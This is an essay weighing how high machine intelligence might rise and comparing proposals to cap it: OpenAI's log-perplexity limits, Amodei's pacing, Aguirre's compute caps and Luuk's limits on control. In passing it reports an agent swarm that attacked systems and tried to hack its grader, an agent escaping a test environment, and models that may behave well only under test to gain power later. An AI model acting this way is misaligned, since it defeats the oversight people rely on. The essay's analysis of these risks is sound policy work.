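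- With a ceiling above any individual, machines could match the best specialist in every field, but a large research organisation could still outperform them.
- With a ceiling above large organisations, machines could become superintelligent in the sense that Genewein and colleagues use.
- With a ceiling near the physical limits, improvement would continue until energy, heat or the speed of light stopped it.

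The table gives rough answers to six questions, assuming that machines eventually come close to the ceiling.

| | Near the human level | Above any individual | Above large organisations | Near the physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check its work? | Yes, but not all of it | Teams of experts can, slowly | Mostly where results are easy to test | Mostly where results are easy to test |
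| Who is responsible? | Its developers and whoever uses it | Above all, whoever sets its permissions | Also whoever hands over control | Also whoever hands over control |
| What threatens a fair sharing of gains and power? | Cheap copies that replace workers and soldiers | Unequal access to expert help | Dominance by one company or country | Permanent claims to resources in space |
| Could it have moral claims? | Possibly, and copies would add up | The same | One system's claim might exceed a person's | Machines might have most of the claims |
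| How much weight does its moral judgement deserve? | As much as a thoughtful person's | As much as a good adviser's | Perhaps a great deal, but no right to rule | The same |
| What long-term future is at stake? | Regimes that could last for centuries | The same | Human control, and perhaps survival | Also the settlement of other galaxies |

### A ceiling near the human level

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, and they don't predict a ceiling. But they assume that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. For ethics, this assumption has much the same effect as a low ceiling, because people can stay in control.

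Staying in control still takes work, since people can fail to check even simple systems. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors who had already recognised the disease.

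Inspection is also difficult because there are so many decisions. If one in every 1,000 is harmful, an inspector who checks 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also want systems to have access only to what their tasks require, to take reversible actions where possible, and to stop automatically when something goes badly wrong.

They give the main responsibility for accidents to the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it, with regulation where the market doesn't punish carelessness. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and prospered, while Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies can avoid blame more easily, because car crashes are obvious, while researchers still dispute how much harm a social media feed does. Many uses of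 AI will probably resemble social media in this respect, even if the systems are no more intelligent than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, so they would rather improve email filters than rely on the model to refuse. They also recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. In their view, the most important risks from normal AI are inequality, surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy, because people and companies will use AI to pursue their own interests.

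### Cheap copies of an ordinary mind

Many questions about sharing wealth and power arise even if no machine ever surpasses a person, because one capable machine can be copied millions of times. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert AI researchers. In their conservative scenario, AI's total research effort grows fivefold a year. If all of that growth came from adding researchers rather than making them more capable, there would be 12.5 million AI researchers after three years, compared with roughly 10 million human ones, and nearly 8 billion after seven. The same calculation applies to AI systems that do office work.

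Suppose a year of some office job costs $80,000 whether a person or a machine does it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the cost of a fixed computing task to fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a year of the machine's work would cost $1,250 after three years, and employers would have little reason to pay a person more than that for identical work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move to other tasks, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and that much of their work will be directing and supervising AI. Even a truck driver's job includes securing the load, inspecting the vehicle and dealing with customers. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if the share of income going to workers shrinks, most income will go to people who own capital and land. The disagreement is largely about whether enough work will remain that machines can't do more cheaply.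 A low ceiling doesn't guarantee that it will, because a machine no more intelligent than a human supervisor may still cost far less.

Copies also matter for political power. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, and they can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a government with loyal automated forces would not face that danger. The machines would not need to be brilliant, and their loyalty could outlast any human supporter's because software can store and copy a regime's values without change. The long-term future could therefore be at stake even with a ceiling near the human level.

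Machines wouldn't need great intelligence to have moral claims either. A baby can't reason as well as an adult, but its pain matters just as much. Nobody knows whether a machine could feel anything, and its statements are poor evidence because its owners have reasons to influence them. A company that sells artificial companions benefits if they seem to have feelings, while one that sells artificial workers benefits if they deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, where chickens are bred for productivity and have no say in how they live.

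If machines did have moral claims, giving each copy a citizen's vote would cause trouble, because a digital citizen that doubled its numbers every day would outvote 100 million people within 27 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting with more modest protections that don't require agreement about consciousness. For example, the law could require that digital minds be able to express their interests accurately and refuse a task for a good reason. It could also forbid restarting a copy that had objected to it.

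Property and political rights could help AI systems take power from people, although fair treatment could give the systems less reason to try. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger, so it seems wise to consider protection from cruelty, which gives a machine little power, separately from the right to own companies or vote.

### A ceiling above any individual

If machines could match the best specialist in every field, a person working alone could no longer reliably judge the machines' work. A team still could, given enough time, but no society would have enough experts to convene a panel for every decision. The difficulty would vary by subject. Mathematicians can check a proof they would never have found, while a government may need years to learn whether a machine's economic advice was good.

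Suppose a machine makes the right diagnosis 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the machine is right in 77% of cases and the doctor in 23%. Always overruling the machine would harm patients, so to add anything, the doctor has to recognise some of the cases in which the machine is wrong and overrule it only then. That may require more time than the hospital allows.

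This makes it unfair to hold the doctor responsible merely for giving the final approval. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people required to approve every decision often end up approving them without real scrutiny. Managers who expect a doctor to approve 200 diagnoses a day should answer for the mistakes that pace makes inevitable.

Expert machines also test Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people with AI will keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat human experts at raising donations and changing political opinions. But people often give to charity willingly, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made to similar tests, and changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice. The results therefore neither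 refute nor support the prediction.

The assumption is also hard to refute, since anything an AI achieves for someone counts as the achievement of a person using AI. A better test would be a definition that Genewein and colleagues mention but don't adopt, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess programs already meet this definition, because a human partner can hardly do better than follow the program. They expect the same to happen in few important tasks. If it happened in many, human supervisors would add little, and competition would push companies to do without them.

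Expert systems would also need instructions for conflicts that their makers can foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Its makers have to decide what it should do when the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how certain it must be before it refuses. Human officials face the same choice, but they disagree with one another. If one company's model did the work of 100,000 officials, the few people who decided its instructions could settle the matter throughout the government.

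### A ceiling above large organisations

A superintelligence could do work that no group of people could fully check. People could still test some results, for instance by running a program or measuring whether a battery lasts longer. They would find it harder to tell whether a plan for the economy contained a hidden flaw, or whether the system had behaved well only because it expected a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI an engineering problem. They note that better AI also helps people detect deception, and that inspectors can look inside a program but not inside a person. They also expect an AI to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in effect, that a sufficiently intelligent system could pass those early tests to gain power later. A record of good behaviour is strong evidence about a careless system but much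 weaker evidence about one that knows what the examiners want to see.

The height of the ceiling can therefore reverse the case for a policy. Releasing a model for anyone to download spreads power and helps independent researchers find its faults, but nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies makes it easier to supervise, but gives those companies more power and makes everyone depend on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this dependence to the reliance on Windows in the 2000s, which let computer worms spread widely. They favour openness for now, with some caution, and want governments to be ready to change course. That readiness helps least with the release of a dangerous model, because a government can allow a release later but can't undo one.

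OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar division. It says that ordinary policy should work if AI is a normal technology, and that systems about as capable as those available in late 2025 should face little extra regulation. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI expects to need close cooperation with several governments. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in light regulation of its current products. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns that a handful of companies could hold power by controlling superintelligence, and says that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient.

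Rivals could agree to share power before any of them has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a country that can choose between a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of controlling all of them. If the value of resources rises with the square root of the amount, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20, on a scale where controlling everything is worth 1. Both sides may therefore prefer to share while neither knows who will win. Once one side had won, it would have little reason to keep the promise, so the agreement would need enforcement that worked even against a superintelligence's owner.

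### Whether a better reasoner should decide

People have often been confidently wrong about morality. Beliefs about witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, and educated people defended slavery for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could eventually reason about ethics better than people do, and they worry that people will ignore its advice out of stubbornness or self-interest.

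A machine that gives better advice might not deserve the power to decide. We can check its election forecasts against the results, but we have no agreed way to check its answers to moral questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a good record in areas people can check might also justify trusting it in areas they can't. This is reasonable for factual questions but much weaker for values, because a skilled fraudster may be right about every fact and still have bad values. If a machine accurately predicts how many people a new motorway will kill and how much time it will save, a government should take those numbers seriously, but their accuracy doesn't show that the time saved is worth the deaths.

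People subject to a decision may also deserve reasons they can assess. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They use it to argue against strict AI laws based on disputed predictions, but it also counts against a law justified only by a superintelligence's recommendation. A machine that understood morality better than we do should be able to help us see some of what we had missed. If it could not, we would have to trust it blindly or forgo its insight, and a more capable machine would not make that choice easier.

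Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. It puts safety ahead of ethics, and defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Training is still imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it.

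Greater intelligence alone would not remove the argument for oversight, which depends on how far people can trust a model. If Claude became ten times more capable tomorrow, its values would be no easier to verify, and its mistakes could do more damage. A high ceiling might therefore prolong the period in which oversight should come first. The phrase "current phase" also doesn't specify an end date or a test for when the phase is over. Unless outsiders take part, a company that could earn more from independent AI would decide when that AI no longer needs human supervision.

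### Claims stronger than ours

The constitution also discusses whether Claude might be conscious or have moral status, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expects its views on this to change. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would follow if machines mattered more than people, whereas most discussions of the subject ask only whether they could matter as much.

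*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that a digital mind might be a "super-beneficiary", a being much better than people at turning resources into well-being. It might need very little to be happy, feel more intense pleasure than any person can, or think so quickly that it lives through years in a single day. A digital mind might instead have a higher moral status, so that its suffering would count for more than the same amount of suffering in a person. That idea is more controversial, since many people believe that all persons have equal status.

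*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out a confusion between one mind whose moral claims outweigh a person's and many minds whose combined claims outweigh those of many people. A billion copies of a machine with an ordinary capacity for happiness could together have far stronger claims than the people of any city, even if no single copy had a stronger claim than one citizen. This would be possible even with a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. Such a ceiling doesn't limit the intensity of feelings, because nobody has shown that more intelligent beings feel more. A higher ceiling makes powerful moral claims more plausible mainly by allowing faster minds and more of them.

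Shulman and Bostrom think ignoring such digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. If the only aim were to maximize total well-being, people might have to give up everything they own. Shulman and Bostrom also consider giving digital minds 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%, which would barely reduce total well-being. People could still be very well off. If total wealth had grown a millionfold, their 0.01% would be 100 times everything people have today.

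The arithmetic is sound, but the promise would be hard to secure. People who held one ten-thousandth of the world's resources would depend on the goodwill of the minds that held the rest. The promise also assumes enormous growth, which a low ceiling on machines' efficiency could prevent. People can ask whether they should create minds with such strong claims before doing so. Shulman and Bostrom want society to plan which kinds of digital mind to create, and that seems easier than dividing the world's resources with them afterwards.

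### A ceiling near the physical limits

If physics were the only limit on machine intelligence, the questions about checking and authority that superintelligence already raises would become more severe. The larger change would be that early decisions could affect much more of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that civilisation could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each of those galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute.

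They also think that settlers could defend a star system more easily than rivals could attack it, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely. A rushed decision by one company or country could then determine who owned most of the reachable universe. They suggest an international agreement not to send settlers beyond the solar system until there has been time to discuss how to share other star systems. Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that such an agreement would sacrifice very little.

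Waste heat would raise questions of justice on Earth long before machines reached Lloyd's limits on computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, even without greenhouse gas emissions. Someone would have to decide how much of the safe heat budget machines could use and who would live with the consequences.

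Space settlement may not need machines anywhere near the physical limits, though. Enough AI researchers at the human expert level might develop the technology, given time. Most of the case for urgency in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on large numbers of AI researchers and rapid progress, which could produce a century's worth of technology in a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect organisations to adopt even very capable AI slowly. They note that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures after Edison's first power station, because factories had to change their layout and reorganise work. The two frameworks disagree more about speed than about the height of the ceiling.

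### What people owe each other at any height

Some duties, such as fairness, are the same under all four assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A parent whom such a method wrongly identifies as dangerous deserves an explanation and a chance to appeal because the decision affects their life, however intelligent the system is.

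The duty to be honest doesn't depend on the ceiling either. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built hardly changed anyone's views, but a company that used one on its customers without their consent would still wrong them by using their trust to influence them secretly. A more persuasive machine would do more harm.

Ethical planning can also start from human dignity instead of a forecast. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the hardships of industrial workers. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, so they don't lose any of it when a machine surpasses them.

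*Rerum Novarum* shows how such an ethics can apply to a new technology without predicting how far the technology will go. Leo XIII argued that a wage should be enough to support a worker, even if the worker had agreed to less out of need. By the same reasoning, a person whose job a machine can do for $1,250 a year still has a claim to a decent living. Whether the money should come from wages, taxes or shares in AI companies depends on how much work remains for people, and so partly on the ceiling.

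In October 2026 the Pope told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His concern about responsibility is a good reason not to let a company blame its software for an accident, but a weaker reason to deny machines protection from cruelty if they can suffer. The law already protects dogs from cruelty while holding their owners responsible for bites.

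An ethics based on human dignity therefore doesn't depend on how capable machines become, but it leaves open what people would owe to a machine that could suffer. Someone who believes that only humans have dignity could still accept a duty not to cause such a machine needless pain, as many people do towards animals. Whether such a machine exists is a question about consciousness, and even knowing the exact ceiling on intelligence would not answer it.

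## Proposals to set a ceiling by agreement

People could also agree on a ceiling for machine intelligence, but it would matter only if it were lower than any natural limit. An agreement not to build a superintelligence, for example, would make a difference only if somebody could otherwise build one.

Advocates of an agreed limit tend to argue first that the natural ceiling is high. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make MIRI's case for government action in five points, starting with the claim that there is no ceiling at the human level. They note that Go programs went in about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If other skills followed that pattern, governments that waited for human-level machines before negotiating a limit would have very little time to reach an agreement. Progress in Go may have been unusually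 quick, though, because a program can practise against itself.

Supporters of an agreed limit don't have to be sure that the natural ceiling is high. If the natural ceiling is lower than the limit, the agreement imposes little burden beyond the inspections. People who expect AI to stall soon therefore have little reason to refuse, unless the agreement relies on a crude measure that would also restrict harmless systems.

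### From closed gates to a speed limit

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes one of the fullest cases for a fixed limit. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, is highly competent but narrow, and an assistant that waits for instructions at every step has little autonomy. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which may be very powerful but lacks that combination.

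Aguirre would enforce this mainly with hard caps on computing power. A cap on training a model would limit how capable it becomes, and a cap on running it would limit how fast it works. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could have them build the caps into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He accepts that humanity may choose to go further once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

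The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published in October 2025, was much shorter. It called for the ban on superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed it. Such a varied group could agree partly because the statement left out the difficult details, such as how an inspector would recognise a superintelligence before it was complete.

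Anthropic's chief executive made a weaker proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

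His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same sort of access as employees, a step Anthropic took without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

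Amodei thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

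Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that in early October several speakers at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders, suggested limiting how intelligent a future system may become. Such a limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI, depending on where companies set it. The conference's rules kept Newton from naming the speakers, who gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues agreed with them.

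In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". He has not endorsed a cap, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's proposal

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on capability itself in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to give people more power over their own lives, and see this as a reason both to keep building smarter systems and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. They propose two principles:

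- AI companies should agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
- A company should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating that it has sufficient safeguards.

The test for the first threshold would be whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal gives no figure for this threshold and names nobody to check compliance. The proposal also does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the proposal has no timetable and never mentions governments, though Altman had told the UN Security Council in September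 that countries should adopt shared standards.

Altman and Brockman argue that successfully aligning an AI system, which means making it pursue what people intend, would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People may still need to control a system that does what they want, since they disagree and change their minds. Suppose a city asked a perfectly aligned system to reduce road deaths, and it redesigned the transport network in a way no engineer could follow. Residents who later wanted their old streets back could not work out for themselves which changes were safe to undo. They could ask the system, but their control would then amount to trusting its answers.

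Nobody could easily confirm that an AI system was perfectly aligned. Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion, and thinks many dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Both arguments concern the gap between what a system does and what people can follow. A system that explained itself unusually well could be more capable without being harder to control, which is a good reason to let the limits rise.

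The words "relative to people" could leave a loophole. If the agreement measured the abilities of people working with AI, every new model would raise the human standard and therefore the limit. A fixed comparison group would prevent this, such as the experts with 2010 technology whom Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence. But then growth in human ability could never justify a higher limit.

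### Testing log-perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI wants to measure progress mainly with log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had suggested this a week earlier. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says Pachocki would tie each limit to a specific safety achievement. For example, companies might agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they had better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

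Log-perplexity has two advantages as a measure. It falls fairly smoothly during training, so a company can often predict the final value and stop before crossing a threshold, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities work only on a finished model. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of chips does not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, calls it a natural metric to build limits around.

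O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score depends on the test text and on how a company splits text into tokens. The second problem is fairly easy to fix by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total error of 760 on the same 4,000 characters. If one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their averages per token are 0.76 and 0.95, and a limit of 0.80 would stop only the first model. The average per character is 0.19 for both.

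Agreeing on the text is harder. Companies would need a sample that none of them had trained on, and a model specialised in medicine might look weak on computer code. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests comparing models within one company first, which would show how fast each company's models were improving but would not yet give a common limit.

Log-perplexity also has no useful human reference point. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. A limit set at human-level prediction would have ruled out systems that could barely hold a conversation. OpenAI's principle concerns intelligence relative to people, so someone would have to work out separately which score corresponds to which human ability.

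Prediction has a natural ceiling, but nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a given improvement removes. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of it if the lowest possible value is 0.60, but only 13% if that value is 0.30. 杨 reports Pachocki's own warning that small improvements could bring very large gains in intelligence as models approach that limit. Evenly spaced thresholds might therefore allow much bigger jumps in intelligence at the end than at the start.

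A limit would also change companies' incentives. They now want the lowest log-perplexity they can get, but under a cap they might want a model to look worse than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to have the model give half the probability in every prediction to a meaningless symbol, which the company could ignore when it used the model. Halving each probability adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so a model with a true score of 0.70 would score 1.39, worse than GPT-3.5. An evaluator inside the company would probably notice, but one who received only the scores would not.

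The most serious weakness of a cap on log-perplexity is that companies can improve a model greatly after it has learned to predict text. In Ivanov's study of downloadable models, capability scores at a fixed log-perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress and would not stop it.

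Ivanov is unsure that the estimate would hold under a real cap, and it could be too high or too low. Companies that could no longer improve the base model would spend more on later training, which might speed up the progress that comes from it. Or the later methods might soon reach the limit of what a fixed base model could support. He adds that halving the rate would still be better than nothing, and might be the right amount.

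O'Shei would instead test which tasks a system can complete, whether it stays within limits on its access, and how it behaves in isolated environments. These tests measure the dangers people care about much more directly. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently, which is harder to imagine for a base model that only predicts text. Log-perplexity could be used to trigger an inspection, and the results of behavioural tests could then determine what happens next.

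### Whether anyone would be bound

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is fair if the companies decide for themselves when to raise the limits, but a rule without a final level can still be strict. Drug regulators set no maximum on how many medicines a company may sell, yet they stop every medicine that lacks evidence of safety. OpenAI's proposal includes no regulator who can refuse to raise the limits.

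OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily delayed some of their work. According to Constantin, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI says the suspension had "a real competitive cost". Faisal reports that on the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei said Anthropic was postponing the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks. These decisions make the companies' concern more credible, but they were temporary, and each company chose its own stopping and starting dates.

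A longer slowdown is risky for a company whose rivals don't join. Suppose a company is six months ahead and slows to 52% of its former speed, while a rival continues as before. The rival gains 0.48 months on it every month and catches up in about a year. The danger may be smaller if the rival has been progressing partly by copying the leader, since it would then slow down too. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

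Even willing companies have difficulty agreeing on such rules, because competition law restricts what rivals can settle between themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Around the end of September, AI leaders signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to develop safety standards. Its supporters called it "morally binding". Newton notes that no single company or country could impose a limit on intelligence, that the means to enforce one don't exist yet, and that the American government was actively opposed.

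Aguirre replies that the chips offer a way to verify an agreement, since so few companies can make them. Governments have controlled nuclear materials in a similar way, and countries with little trust in each other could still count chips. But someone would have to design the security features, put them in new chips and account for the millions already in use, so this approach would suit an agreement several years away better than one next spring.

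Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, that the AI industry should not be setting its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Limiting every company to the same rate of improvement keeps the leader in front, whereas under a common maximum the others eventually catch up, so a leading company gives up more by proposing a maximum.

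Amodei's request for legislation partly answers Karpf, because elected politicians would make the final decision. OpenAI also says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and it has held a similar view since at least 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published that year, the company wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Its November 2026 proposal still does not include one.

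### Limiting powers instead of intelligence

Some critics think intelligence is the wrong thing to limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems know and what they are able to do. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes a system's effect on the world, which he calls its competence, with the formula

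$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

$I$ is intelligence, $K$ is relevant knowledge and $C$ is control, meaning the actions a system has the access and permission to carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. The last term covers damage that requires no understanding, such as pressing a button that should have been locked. With $I$ at 1 and both $K$ and $C$ at 0.5, competence is 1.0. Halving intelligence lowers it to 0.875, while halving control lowers it to 0.5.

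That result follows from the way Luuk built the formula, since control appears in every term and intelligence in only one. His simulations provide more independent support. A simulated researcher looks for useful discoveries by testing one idea at a time. Greater intelligence helps it choose better ideas but doesn't make the tests faster. Even a researcher that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as they might be in software. In the software setting, a superintelligent researcher finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed outside authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times.

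Luuk concludes that compulsory approvals slow a superintelligence disproportionately, because it loses so little time to anything else. But the simulated researcher can only wait for approval, and can't forge it, persuade an official to grant it or find an unguarded way around it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems outside their task, so limits on control failed there even without superintelligence. Luuk counts hacking as a gain in control, and accepts that his safeguards are weakest where everything happens inside computers. He recommends designing systems so that important actions require a slow physical step.

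Restricting an AI's powers makes sense at any level of intelligence, and it works for systems that already exist. It can't fully replace a limit on intelligence, because the restrictions hold only while the people who design and guard them can anticipate what a system might try.

### Level, rate, computing power or use

The proposals cap different things, and each leaves a different way for AI to become more powerful.

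| Cap on | Proposal | How AI could still become more powerful | Main difficulty for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | OpenAI | Through abilities that the chosen measure misses | Agreeing on a measure |
| Rate of improvement | Amodei | By steady gains, with no final level | Measuring the gain from one model to the next |
| Computing power | Aguirre | Through better algorithms | Finding hidden or scattered chips |
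| Permitted uses | Luuk | Through greater intelligence within the permitted uses | Noticing when a system exceeds its permissions |

A cap on the rate of improvement avoids the argument over where AI should finally stop, but it requires precise measurement, which is not yet available. When METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, estimates from reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. An inspector with those figures could not have enforced a limit of 1.5 times that pace.

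Computing power is easier to count, but a fixed cap on it would lose its effect over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, because algorithms improve, developers need only a third as much computing each year for the same result. At that rate, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability constant. A cap of 100,000 chips would fall to fewer than two after ten years, and inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary offices instead of a few huge data centres. In practice, the computing needed might fall more slowly, because researchers also need large experiments to find better algorithms, and because there may be a limit to how much algorithms can improve.

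Any effective cap will also delay or prevent some benefits. Aguirre thinks Tool AI could transform medicine and science without the dangerous combination of properties, while OpenAI and Amodei rely on the limit being temporary or the slowdown being moderate. If people can raise the limit later, setting it too low does less harm. A limit set too high is harder to correct, because developers will still know how to build the last system even if a law forbids the next one.
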